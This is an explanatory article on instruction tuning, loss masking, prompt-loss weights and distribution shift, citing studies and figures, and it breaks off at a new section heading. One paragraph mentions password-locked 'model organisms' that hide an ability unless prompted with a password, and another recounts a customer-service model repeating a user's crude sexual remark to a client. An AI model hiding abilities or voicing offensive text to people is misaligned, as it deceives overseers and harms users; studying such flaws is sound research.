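# Instruction tuning and in-context behaviour: why learned behaviours may not generalise out of distribution

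## Base models, instruction tuning and what "out of distribution" means

In instruction tuning, developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it further on prompts paired with the responses it should give, so that it answers a request instead of continuing it. The training prompts cover only a small part of what people later type, and researchers disagree about how far the trained behaviour carries over to the rest.

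A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but not yet tuned. In an example from the textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* in the RLHF Book, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while a tuned model would answer that it is Paris. Fortune (2022) described the same problem with GPT-3, the base model OpenAI presented in 2020, which might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more phrases of the same kind.

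### What a base model does with a prompt

Pretraining teaches a model next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the following sum small over the whole body of text:

$$L = -\sum_j \log p(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Each term in the sum is the penalty for one token, which is zero if the model gave full probability to the token that came next and grows as that probability falls. To generate text, the model picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and repeats. On web pages, a question about a capital city often appears in a quiz, followed by similar questions, so more questions are a good prediction. The sum has no term for how useful the text is to the person who wrote the prompt.

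The same tendency to continue a pattern is also useful. If a few questions with their answers come before the one about France, the most likely continuation becomes an answer. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning, meaning that the model adapts to a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. They distinguished zero-shot prompts, with only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, with a single worked example, and few-shot prompts, with typically 10 to 100. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The researchers deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining.

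### Instruction tuning and the chat template

Instruction tuning does change the weights. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fine-tuning a pretrained model to respond to a wide variety of natural-language requests that give some indication of the task. The training sum is the same as the one above, except that developers usually include only the response tokens.

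A tuned model also needs a signal for where the request ends and the answer begins. The chat template provides this by placing fixed markers around each message to show its role: system for standing instructions from the developer, user for the person, and assistant for the model. Suppose, as in the textbook's example, that the system message asks for replies in the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template combines these into a single string. The pirate instruction comes first, between markers that open and close the system turn, followed by the question, between markers that open and close the user's turn. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

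From there the model predicts the next token, as it did before tuning. In the tuning data a response always followed that last marker, so a response is now the likely continuation, and generation stops when the model produces a closing marker. If the user asks a second question, the software adds the reply and the new question to the string and runs the model on all of it, so the conversation history is part of the prompt.

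In a small training exercise that accompanies RLHF Book, a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops where it should.

### The stages of post-training, and where they came from

Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given target text. Standard instruction tuning is one type of SFT. Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

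*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this sequence for InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI used roughly 13,000 prompts with answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of GPT-3. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts then trained the SFT model to score well on the reward model. This last stage also subtracted a KL penalty at each token, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. The penalty keeps the model close to the behaviour it learned in supervised fine-tuning and limits how far it can move towards text that the reward model overrates.

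Training on instructions is slightly older than InstructGPT. In 2021 and 2022 several groups rewrote existing language-processing datasets as instructions with answers and trained one model on many tasks at once. Natural Instructions had 61 tasks, FLAN had 62, and the collection behind the model T0 had 176. *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) then assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Its 11-billion-parameter model was tested on 119 English tasks kept out of its training. The model scored 9.9 points higher than the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT on overlap with reference answers.

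OpenAI got the opposite ranking on prompts from its own customers. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data and compared the resulting models with InstructGPT. Human raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. OpenAI attributes this partly to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in the academic datasets, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The two comparisons used different competing models and different measures, so they are not exactly comparable, but in each the model whose tuning data was more like the test did better.

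### Two senses of "out of distribution"

People describe that pattern as a model failing out of distribution, but the phrase is incomplete unless they specify which data the prompt differs from. A tuned model has been trained on at least two datasets, and they differ enormously in breadth.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, defines distribution shift formally. If x is an input and y is its correct output, a dataset has a distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and two datasets can differ in either factor or both. In the review's terms, a change in p(x) alone is covariate shift, a change in p(y | x) alone is label shift, and a change in both is full shift. The review also treats the pretraining, fine-tuning and test distributions as separate, and classifies a shift by which of them it occurs between.

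In the first of the two relevant senses of "out of distribution", a prompt is unlike the tuning data but common in pretraining data. InstructGPT's tuning data were over 96% English. When the OpenAI team asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote the story in French. Given the same prompt, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French. Both models had seen French prose in the same pretraining, but French requests followed by responses were rare. The paper claims only that InstructGPT "sometimes" follows instructions in other languages, and this one example doesn't show how often it succeeds.

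In the second sense, the prompt is unlike anything in either training stage. For example, a tuned model might have to read the output of a company's internal software, in a notation the company's engineers invented after the model's training ended. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *At the Edge of Understanding* that it is difficult to define truly out-of-distribution data for a model with massive pretraining, because almost anything may have been in the training data. They therefore trained a small model from scratch on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, so that typos were certain to be new to it. Nobody outside the developer can check whether an input is new to a large commercial model. Much published work therefore assumes a shift without verifying it, which the 2022 review calls "assumed shift".

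*SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* calls a task "unseen" if the tuning data contains no instances of it, and also excludes training tasks built from the same source dataset as a test task. This is a strict standard for tuning, but it doesn't cover pretraining, where the data may have included examples of the test tasks.

In these formal terms, tuning introduces a label shift, because the correct output for the same input can change. For the bare question about France, the right continuation may be another question in pretraining, but in tuning it is "Paris". The review mentions a standard remedy, which is to add an indicator to the input that distinguishes the two cases. The chat template can serve as such an indicator, but a trained behaviour could then come to depend on the template's markers. This is one reason to care about a prompt's format as well as its content.

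### How a prompt can differ from the tuning prompts

A prompt can differ from the tuning data in wording, task, language, length, the number of turns before it, and whether it contains worked examples, documents or tool output. Several of these usually change together.

Even small changes in wording can reduce accuracy. Suresh and colleagues added one typo to each of 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.01%. The reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, although it appeared to detect the typos in most of its reasoning traces. Typos are common in web text, so exposure during pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that language models withstand mild shifts, but their performance can drop abruptly when the text moves to another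 language or to very specialised jargon. The French frog example suggests that the effect of switching languages depends a good deal on how much of the new language was in the model's pretraining data.

Of the twelve tuning datasets that Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared in 2023, nine consisted of single exchanges, and even the most conversational averaged only 3.2 turns. Average prompt length varied twentyfold between datasets. Developers now have larger and more varied collections, but a conversation of eighty turns, or a prompt made up mostly of retrieved documents, would have been out of distribution for nearly all of those twelve. Tool use complicates this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a task can resemble pretraining data while the goal or the protocol of interaction has changed, so the model looks robust on a benchmark but still fails in use.

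Distribution shift also occurs in ordinary use. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries to OpenAI's models, by date, user group and place. They tuned one copy of a base model on one group's prompts and another copy on prompts that matched the test group, then had GPT-4o judge which copy answered the test prompts better. Over 192 such settings, the mismatched model lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. The effect is large, since two equally good models would each lose at most half. However, the loss rate doesn't show much about how much worse the losing answers were. Some of the gap could also reflect which models wrote the training answers, because WildChat's responses come from several OpenAI models.

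### Losing an ability and not using it

When a tuned model does badly on an unfamiliar prompt, tuning may have damaged the ability, or the ability may be intact but the prompt may fail to bring it out. The InstructGPT paper reports an example of the second case in the untuned GPT-3, which can summarise code and answer questions about it but "requires more careful prompting". OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) accordingly described tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities gained in pretraining.

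Instruction tuning can also lower a model's performance. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, the tuned model scored 32.67 points below the base model. With eight examples, it scored 91.5%, against 95.4% for the base model. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so it already had most of the ability it failed to show without examples. The size of the first gap may partly reflect how the answers were sampled. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, and the study used a method that forces varied openings for the base model but ordinary repeated sampling for the tuned model.

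In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a model has lost a skill. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Super-NaturalInstructions, whose answers are mostly short, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks dropped from 39.3 to 4.5 even with three worked examples in the prompt. The model may have lost the skill, or it may have learned to give brief answers that leave no room for the reasoning steps. The benchmark score is consistent with either explanation. Finding another prompt that restores the performance would show that the skill survived. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that it was lost, because such a prompt may still exist.

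Brown and colleagues warned in 2020 that fine-tuning a large model on a narrow range of data can make it too specific to that range. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning generalises well if the prompts are diverse and the target answers include written-out reasoning. They can both be right, for different data and prompts. To tell when each is right, we need to know how tuning changes a model's use of its context, and on which prompts that change holds.

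## Training only on response tokens: what the masked loss fixes and what it leaves open

To count only the response tokens in instruction tuning, developers keep the pretraining sum and multiply each term by an entry from a loss mask, a list with a one or a zero for every token:

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if token $j$ belongs to the response and 0 if it belongs to the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained all the models in their 2023 comparison of tuning datasets with this mask, and the RLHF Book lists it as one of the few differences between instruction tuning and pretraining.

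The mask takes a few lines of code. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which tunes small Qwen3 models, applies the chat template to everything before the assistant's turn and counts the resulting tokens. It then sets the target at each of those positions to −100, a value that the loss calculation skips.

The effect of the mask is easiest to see on a whole training example. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, the log-probability of the full string splits into two parts:

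$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

Training on every token raises both the probability of the prompt and the probability of the response given the prompt. The mask removes the first of these from the loss, so training no longer rewards the model for assigning the prompt a high probability. The model still conditions on the prompt when it predicts the response. This suits how people use an assistant, since the person supplies the prompt and the model only has to write the answer.

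### How much of the loss comes from the prompt

Suppose a prompt has eight tokens and its response has four. Each prompt token has a loss of 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the model gave each one a probability of about 0.05. It gave the response tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Tokens | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Eight prompt tokens | about 0.05 each | 24.00 |
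| First response token | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second response token | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third response token | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Fourth response token | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Response total | | 2.41 |

With the mask the loss is 2.41. Without it the loss is 26.41, and about 91% of that comes from the prompt.

Training software usually reports the average loss per token instead of the sum. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a report on a small chat model for the Luganda language, divides the masked sum by the number of tokens included in the loss. In the example this gives 2.41 / 4 = 0.60 with the mask and 26.41 / 12 = 2.20 without it, for the same model and the same text, so loss curves from the two kinds of training aren't comparable. Averaging also gives each response token a weight of one quarter with the mask, compared with one twelfth without it.

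Real datasets vary in how closely they resemble the example. In FLAN V2, one of the twelve collections that Wang and colleagues compared, the average prompt was more than eleven times as long as the average response. In GPT4-Alpaca, which pairs short instructions with answers written by GPT-4, the average response was nearly six times as long as the average prompt. Dropping the mask would change training a great deal on FLAN V2 and much less on GPT4-Alpaca.

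The prompt's share of the gradient, which the optimiser uses to update each weight, can differ from its 91% share of the loss. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each token in its vocabulary. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient on that token's score has size $1 - p$, which cannot exceed 1, while the loss can grow without limit. Each prompt token in the example therefore contributes 0.95, and the four response tokens contribute 0.5, 0.75, 0.2 and 0.1. On this crude measure, the prompt's share drops to 83%.

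Over many examples it can drop much further, because gradients from different examples can cancel. If users open their messages with one of twenty equally common words, the best possible prediction gives each word 5%, and the average loss on that token can't fall below 3.0 nats. Once the model makes that prediction, the average gradient is zero, because the examples pull towards different words. Some of the loss on real prompts must be of this kind, since people phrase the same request in many ways. It adds noise to individual training steps without moving the weights in any consistent direction.

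### Masked tokens still shape the model

A model still uses masked tokens during training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on a model for Indian languages, says that earlier system and user messages "remain visible as context" although they don't count in the objective. *Pearl-Chat* is less precise when it describes gradients as flowing "strictly through the assistant generated tokens", which comes close to saying that the model ignores masked tokens. The gradient starts at the assistant tokens, but it also flows back through the model's processing of the masked tokens.

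A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. In the step called attention, each position takes in information from the vectors at earlier positions. The prediction of the third response token therefore depends on the vectors at the prompt positions, and so does the loss on that token. If $h_i$ is the vector at prompt position $i$ in some middle layer, and $\ell_j$ is the loss on response token $j$, then

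$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{response}} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}$$

The mask removes the prompt tokens' own losses from this sum, but the response tokens' losses remain and are generally nonzero. The gradient continues from $h_i$ into the weights that produced it, so a loss on responses alone can teach a model to process prompts differently, for example to encode the requested language or length in a form that later positions can use. The model gets no direct training in predicting the next word of the user's message. The last prompt position, usually the marker that opens the assistant's turn, does get direct training, because the model predicts the first word of the response from it.

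A model uses the same weights at every position, so an update that improves responses also changes what the model would predict in the middle of a user's message. The masked loss doesn't control how those predictions change.

Instruction tuning may even make a model better at predicting what users write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several models predict messages that real people sent to ChatGPT, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. The base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98.3 on these messages, and the instruction-tuned version had 26.2, or about 3.3 nats per token. This isn't a clean test of masking, because the tuned model had also learned the chat format, which by itself should make the start of a user's turn easier to predict.

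*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tested for the same side effect by adding the marker that opens a user's turn after an assistant's reply and having the same model generate the user's next message. Across 11 models from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, the quality of these messages was not related to task accuracy. A model could solve the problem and then write a user message unlike anything in a real conversation. One would expect this if training rewarded good answers and changed the generated user text only as a by-product, but the finding doesn't establish that as the cause.

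### The mask for a conversation

Longer conversations need a further decision, because an early reply is a response at one point and part of the prompt at the next. The alignment researcher Sam Marks gives an example in *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, a forum post. A user asks for a joke and the assistant refuses to engage in humour. The user answers with a sarcastic compliment, and the assistant adds that it also refuses to recognise sarcasm. RLHF Book describes two masks that developers use for such data:

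| Part of the string | Every reply counts | Only the last reply counts |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a joke, with its markers | 0 | 0 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's first turn | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal to engage in humour, with closing marker | 1 | 0 |
| Sarcastic compliment, with its markers | 0 | 0 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's second turn | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal to recognise sarcasm, with closing marker | 1 | 1 |

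A developer who counts only the last reply can still train on the earlier ones by "unrolling" the conversation into separate examples, one ending after each reply. Marks accepts either this or counting every reply in a single string. The two methods give the same loss when it is summed over the data, because each prediction depends only on earlier text, so the sarcastic compliment can't affect the loss on the refusal before it. If the software instead averages the loss within each example, unrolling gives each reply the same weight, while a single string gives each token the same weight and so favours long replies. Counting only the last reply without unrolling leaves the earlier ones out of training, which may be what a developer wants if the early replies in a dataset are poor.

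Developers also differ on whether to include control tokens, such as the marker that ends each reply, in the loss. Wang and colleagues included the end marker, which is how their models learned to stop. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish model trained with both control tokens and the user's instructions masked. If the mask covers the end marker, the model gets no direct training in when to end its turn. The mask can also exclude some of the assistant's own text. The Indic model's developers applied the loss only to the assistant passages they wanted the model to learn, and left the tool results in place as context.

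### The case for masking in alignment research

Marks wrote his post to warn against leaving out the mask and training on the whole transcript. He calls this by far the most common mistake he sees in empirical alignment research, and says he finds it in almost every project he supervises. He argues that a researcher typically wants a model to give a certain type of response to certain queries, and probably doesn't want it to learn to write the queries.

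One commenter asked why the extra training should do any harm, since models often get better at their main task when they also train on related ones, and pretraining depends on this. The commenter also asked whether Marks was warning against a mistake in deployed products or only in experiments on generalisation. Marks answered that he mainly had research in mind, and that he would be mildly surprised, though not shocked, if unmasked training frequently caused strange effects in ordinary commercial use.

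An experiment on what response training does to a model needs to train only on responses. *MathShikkha* (2026) makes this point about its own design. It compared small models trained on Bangla mathematics problems with only the final answer as the target against models trained on written-out reasoning. It used the same mask in both conditions, because counting prompt tokens in just one would have mixed the effect of the mask with the effect of the reasoning. Counting them in both would also have skewed the comparison, because a bare answer is much shorter than a worked solution, so the prompt would have made up far more of the loss in the answer-only condition.

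The discussion under Marks's post includes anecdotes and proposed mechanisms for how unmasked training might also make models worse, but no controlled comparison. One commenter trains "model organisms", which are models given a known flaw so that researchers can study it. Some are password-locked, so they show an ability only if the prompt contains a password. The commenter found it easier to train in the desired behaviour without disturbing the model's other abilities when the loss was computed only on the assistant's text, and thought this mattered most with long system prompts.

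The commenter suggested two reasons. First, many researchers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. An adapter has limited capacity, and prompt tokens may use some of it. Second, hundreds of examples can share one system prompt, and a model that trains on it each time may memorise it word for word and degrade, as models do when trained repeatedly on the same text.

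These explanations lead to different predictions. If capacity is the problem, the harm should shrink with a larger adapter and mostly disappear when all the weights are trainable. If repetition is the problem, varying the system prompt should fix it at any adapter size. Nobody in the discussion reported trying either test.

The anecdotes vary in value. One participant noticed that a model had been through unmasked training because an interpretability tool, which reads a model's internal states, showed it strongly predicting what the human would say before the human had said anything. Training on $\log p(x)$ should produce this. A more worrying anecdote concerned a customer service model from 2021, which made a grossly inappropriate sexual comment during a demonstration to a potential customer. Its developer eventually worked out that a user had once said the same thing to the model. Repeating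 users' text as the assistant's own is a real hazard for a product, but this is one second-hand case from the early days of chat tuning.

Even a correct mask doesn't keep all user text out of the loss. Another participant pointed out that assistants often quote the user's request, sometimes whole paragraphs of it, and these quoted words count fully towards the loss because they are response tokens. The participant guessed that a model could learn from this when to copy a passage without learning to write such passages from scratch. The gradient calculation above supports this guess. Once a model is copying, it gives each next word a probability close to 1, so the gradient on that word's score is close to zero. A user's message is much harder to predict when the context contains no earlier copy of it.

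### What the loss leaves undetermined

The mask settles which tokens count, but the choice of training prompts has a larger bearing on how a model behaves on new ones. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts in the tuning data and $q(y \mid x)$ the distribution of responses to each prompt. Training on responses tries to minimise the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ -\log p(y \mid x) \right]$$

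Prompts that never occur in $D$ add nothing to this average, so two models that behave identically on every training prompt have the same loss, however much they differ on other prompts.

Suppose a tuning set contains only English requests and answers. One model trained on it might answer a French request, as InstructGPT did when asked for a story about a frog. Another might respond with more French requests, as the untuned GPT-3 did. If both do equally well on the English examples, they have the same loss. Which one a developer gets depends on the pretrained weights and on the optimiser, which moves those weights in small steps chosen for English text. Every step also changes the model's behaviour in French, because the model uses the same weights for both languages, but the tuning set has no French answers to correct the result.

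In practice, training also affects responses to some prompts that aren't in the data, because a new prompt that produces nearly the same internal vectors as a training prompt will get nearly the same response. The number of prompts that benefit depends on which ones the pretrained model already represents as similar, and no term in the loss directly controls this.

Removing the mask would not supply the missing examples of requests with good answers. It adds $-\log p(x)$ to the loss for the prompts in the data, which trains the model to write those prompts. Suppose the developer had also collected a few hundred French requests but had no answers to them. Masked training would get nothing from these requests, while unmasked training would make the model better at writing French requests, which GPT-3 could already do before tuning. Neither method would train the model on a French request followed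 by a good answer.

Masking can't by itself explain why tuned models fail on unfamiliar prompts, because a model trained on every token of the same dataset also sees no responses to those prompts. Including prompt tokens in the loss may still change how a model generalises, for better or worse, through its effect on the shared weights, and several groups have measured this. But the surest way to constrain a model's behaviour on some kind of prompt is to include that kind of prompt, with answers, in the training data. RLHF Book likewise advises that the best training prompts are similar to the tasks the model will later have to do.

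### Training on the user's side of the conversation

Naous and colleagues reversed the usual mask and trained models to write the user's messages. They started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. They trained on 343,951 of the remaining conversations. They put all of each user's conversations in either the training set or the test set.

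A conversation with $K$ user messages became $K + 1$ training examples. In each of the first $K$, the model had to produce the user's next message from the conversation so far. In the last, it had to produce a special token that ends the conversation. The model also received a one-line summary, written by GPT-4o, of what the user wanted. This summary was needed to steer the simulated user towards a chosen task, but it was deliberately vague because the model merely repeated a complete one.

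The larger of the two models, UserLM-8b, was trained from the base version of Llama 3 8B. Its perplexity on messages from unfamiliar WildChat users was 5.6, compared with 26.2 for the instruction-tuned Llama of the same size. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, it was 14.9, compared with 40.3. Starting from the instruction-tuned model gave worse results on most measures. For example, an AI-text detector rated UserLM-8b's messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 57% when training started from the instruction-tuned model and 90% for real users' messages. The researchers conclude that a base model is a neutral starting point for either role, and that assistant training makes the user's role harder to learn.

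Most earlier work had simulated users by prompting an assistant model to play one. Naous and colleagues also tried this, asking for short messages, occasional typos and details spread over several turns. The detector still gave the assistants' messages a 0% to 3% chance of being human. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the other party replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. If the simulator then offered an answer, it had returned to the assistant's role. GPT-4o did this in 61% of 2,000 trials and UserLM-8b in 6%. So the trained role persisted despite an explicit instruction to drop it, even though the instruction was in plain language and the role was easy to describe.

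Naous and colleagues also claim, on weaker evidence, that better assistants make worse simulated users. GPT-4o kept to the user's role and stated aim less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but its opening messages were more varied. Comparing a handful of models can't separate the effect of an assistant's quality from other differences between them. The discussion section of their paper, *Flipping the Dialogue*, claims only that stronger assistants are not necessarily better simulators. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has since compared prompted assistants with Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters trained on user messages. It also usefully tests whether a simulated user complains at the points in a conversation where the real user did.

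In the test most relevant to assistants, GPT-4o tried to solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks in conversation with each simulated user. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The assistant's weights were the same both times, so only the user's messages can account for the 17-point drop.

Some of the drop has little to do with unfamiliar prompts, however. UserLM-8b passed on about 76% of the information in each task, compared with about 85% for the GPT-based simulators, and an assistant can't meet a requirement it is never given. UserLM-8b also added its own demands in 44% of cases, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. To get usable conversations, the researchers had to prevent their model from ending them and reject messages of more than 25 words, which tended to reveal the whole problem at once. These restrictions made the conversations longer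 and the requests more fragmentary than they would otherwise have been, and errors can build up over a long conversation whether or not the prompts are unfamiliar. Also, no one outside OpenAI knows how many messages like these were in GPT-4o's tuning data. The experiment is good evidence that tests with cooperative simulated users overrate assistants, but weaker evidence about why.

Testing whether the training prompts are responsible requires changing only the prompts. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one three-billion-parameter assistant in conversations of up to five rounds, each copy with a different simulated user. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model prompted to act as a person. Another was the same model after fine-tuning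 on user messages from WildChat. The training method and the judges that scored the conversations were the same for every copy.

The researchers then asked 283 people to talk to the assistants and choose between them. The copy trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people noticed no improvement, even though its scores with the role-playing model had risen. The copy trained with the fine-tuned user model won 58.1%, give or take 3.8 points. Suh and colleagues attribute the first copy's failure to distribution shift, since real people write messages that a role-playing model rarely produces.

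They also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations with real users. The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant in 55.4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user model did so in 68.4%. Giving the role-playing model real opening messages raised its assistant's win rate to 59.9%, and giving it random personality descriptions raised it to 61.3%. A larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, but a 32-billion-parameter version of the fine-tuned user model raised its assistant's win rate to 75.0%. The advantage was greatest in creative writing and role play. It was not significant in mathematics or coding, where answer quality depends less on how well the assistant understands the user.

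Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model writes itself, so this experiment doesn't test the masked loss. As with the masked loss, though, the assistant got a training signal only on its replies to the messages its simulated user sent. The WildBench figures probably overstate the benefit of the fine-tuned user model, because both the benchmark and that model's training data come from WildChat. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with live participants, where the gain was about eight points above an even split.

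## What happens when prompt tokens count in the loss

Instead of masking the prompt completely or counting it in full, a developer can give prompt and response tokens separate weights:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{prompt}} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}) + \lambda_r \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{response}} \log p(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right]$$

Here $\lambda_p$ is the prompt loss weight, $\lambda_r$ is the response weight, $t_{<i}$ is the tokens before token $i$, and $N$ is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Setting $(\lambda_p, \lambda_r)$ to (0, 1) gives the masked loss, and (1, 1) gives full-sequence training, which Renduchintala, in *Taken for Granted?*, describes as continued pretraining.

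A small prompt weight can give the prompt a large share of the loss. In the earlier twelve-token example, the prompt's share is about 9% at a weight of 0.01 and half at a weight of 0.1.

Until January 2024, customers who fine-tuned OpenAI's models could set the weight of prompt tokens in the loss. The default was 0.01, and OpenAI's documentation said that this weight could stabilise training when responses were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) found no study that had tested this claim, so they tested it in *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?*

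### Short answers and long prompts

Huerta-Enochian and Ko trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten prompt loss weights between 0 and 1, two base models (LLaMA 1 7B and LLaMA 2 7B), and three versions of Alpaca, a set of instructions with machine-written answers. They kept the response weight at 1 and tested each model on thirteen benchmarks.

In two of the datasets, where responses averaged 3.3 and 7.8 times the length of the prompts, the prompt weight had no statistically significant effect. The regressions did not converge properly, however, so this is only weak evidence that the weight doesn't matter. In the third dataset, responses were about a twelfth as long as the prompts, and performance rose and then fell as the weight increased. The fitted curve peaked at a weight of 0.242.

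That figure is a compromise between two kinds of task. Scores on four benchmarks with multiple-choice or short answers peaked at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, with gains of less than two percentage points. Scores on AlpacaEval and PandaLM, which ask for long answers, peaked near a weight of 1, with gains of about 20 points. Before fitting the curve, the researchers rescaled each benchmark's scores to run from 0 to 1, so a two-point gain on one benchmark counted as much as a 20-point gain on another.

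The researchers made the short-answer dataset by reversing long-answer examples, so that the prompt contained the original answer and the model had to guess the question. In one example, the prompt contains an assistant's answer about the president of South Korea, and the correct response is "Who is the President of South Korea?" With the mask, the model mostly learns to write questions. Without it, the model also learns to write the answers, because they are in the prompt. This probably explains a good part of the 20-point gain on long answers, and the same effect wouldn't occur with ordinary short-answer data, where users write the prompts. The curve had a similar shape on two other short-answer datasets, but the researchers had made those by the same reversal.

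Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, avoided this problem by using datasets with their original prompts and responses. Their method, instruction modelling, is full-sequence training that leaves the chat template's fixed markers out of the loss. They trained Llama 2 7B with and without the prompt loss and tested it on 21 benchmarks. One was AlpacaEval 1.0, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table also gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely the model's answers to its training prompts match the training answers.

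| Tuning data | Prompt length divided by response length | AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate, masked → with prompt loss | Overlap with training answers (BLEU), masked → with prompt loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 26.3 | 4.42 → 9.78 | 72.43 → 69.20 |
| Less Tydiqa | 5.9 | 5.12 → 10.10 | 69.21 → 65.63 |
| Less BBH ICL | 3.3 | 36.20 → 44.15 | 60.96 → 53.94 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 0.6 | 13.42 → 15.11 | 60.99 → 59.04 |
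| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 0.6 | 16.29 → 19.52 | 72.26 → 70.50 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 0.3 | 21.54 → 30.77 | 61.76 → 60.61 |
| LIMA | 0.1 | 33.06 → 32.94 | 18.15 → 17.30 |

Prompt loss more than doubled the win rate on Less MMLU Chat, which has long prompts and very short answers, but didn't improve it on LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples with long answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that prompt loss helps most when prompts are long and responses brief. Alpagasus Dolly 9k is an exception, because it had the largest gain in points even though its responses are more than three times as long as its prompts. Shi and colleagues also found larger gains with fewer training examples, in samples of 1,000 to 35,000 where prompts were about ten times as long as responses. But LIMA was the smallest of the seven datasets and showed no improvement, so a small dataset isn't enough by itself.

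Better data helped far more than counting prompt tokens in the loss. Counting them doubled the win rate of the model trained on Less MMLU Chat, but that model still lost nine out of ten comparisons. The same base model won a third of its comparisons after conventional training on LIMA, which has less than a tenth as many examples.

On the 18 more traditional language tasks, prompt loss raised the average score for all seven datasets, but only the LIMA model, at 49.60, scored above the untuned model's 49.32. With Alpagasus Dolly 9k, conventional tuning lowered the average to 45.54, and prompt loss brought it back to 48.00. So prompt loss mostly reduced the damage from tuning on these tasks rather than adding new ability.

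### Changing both weights

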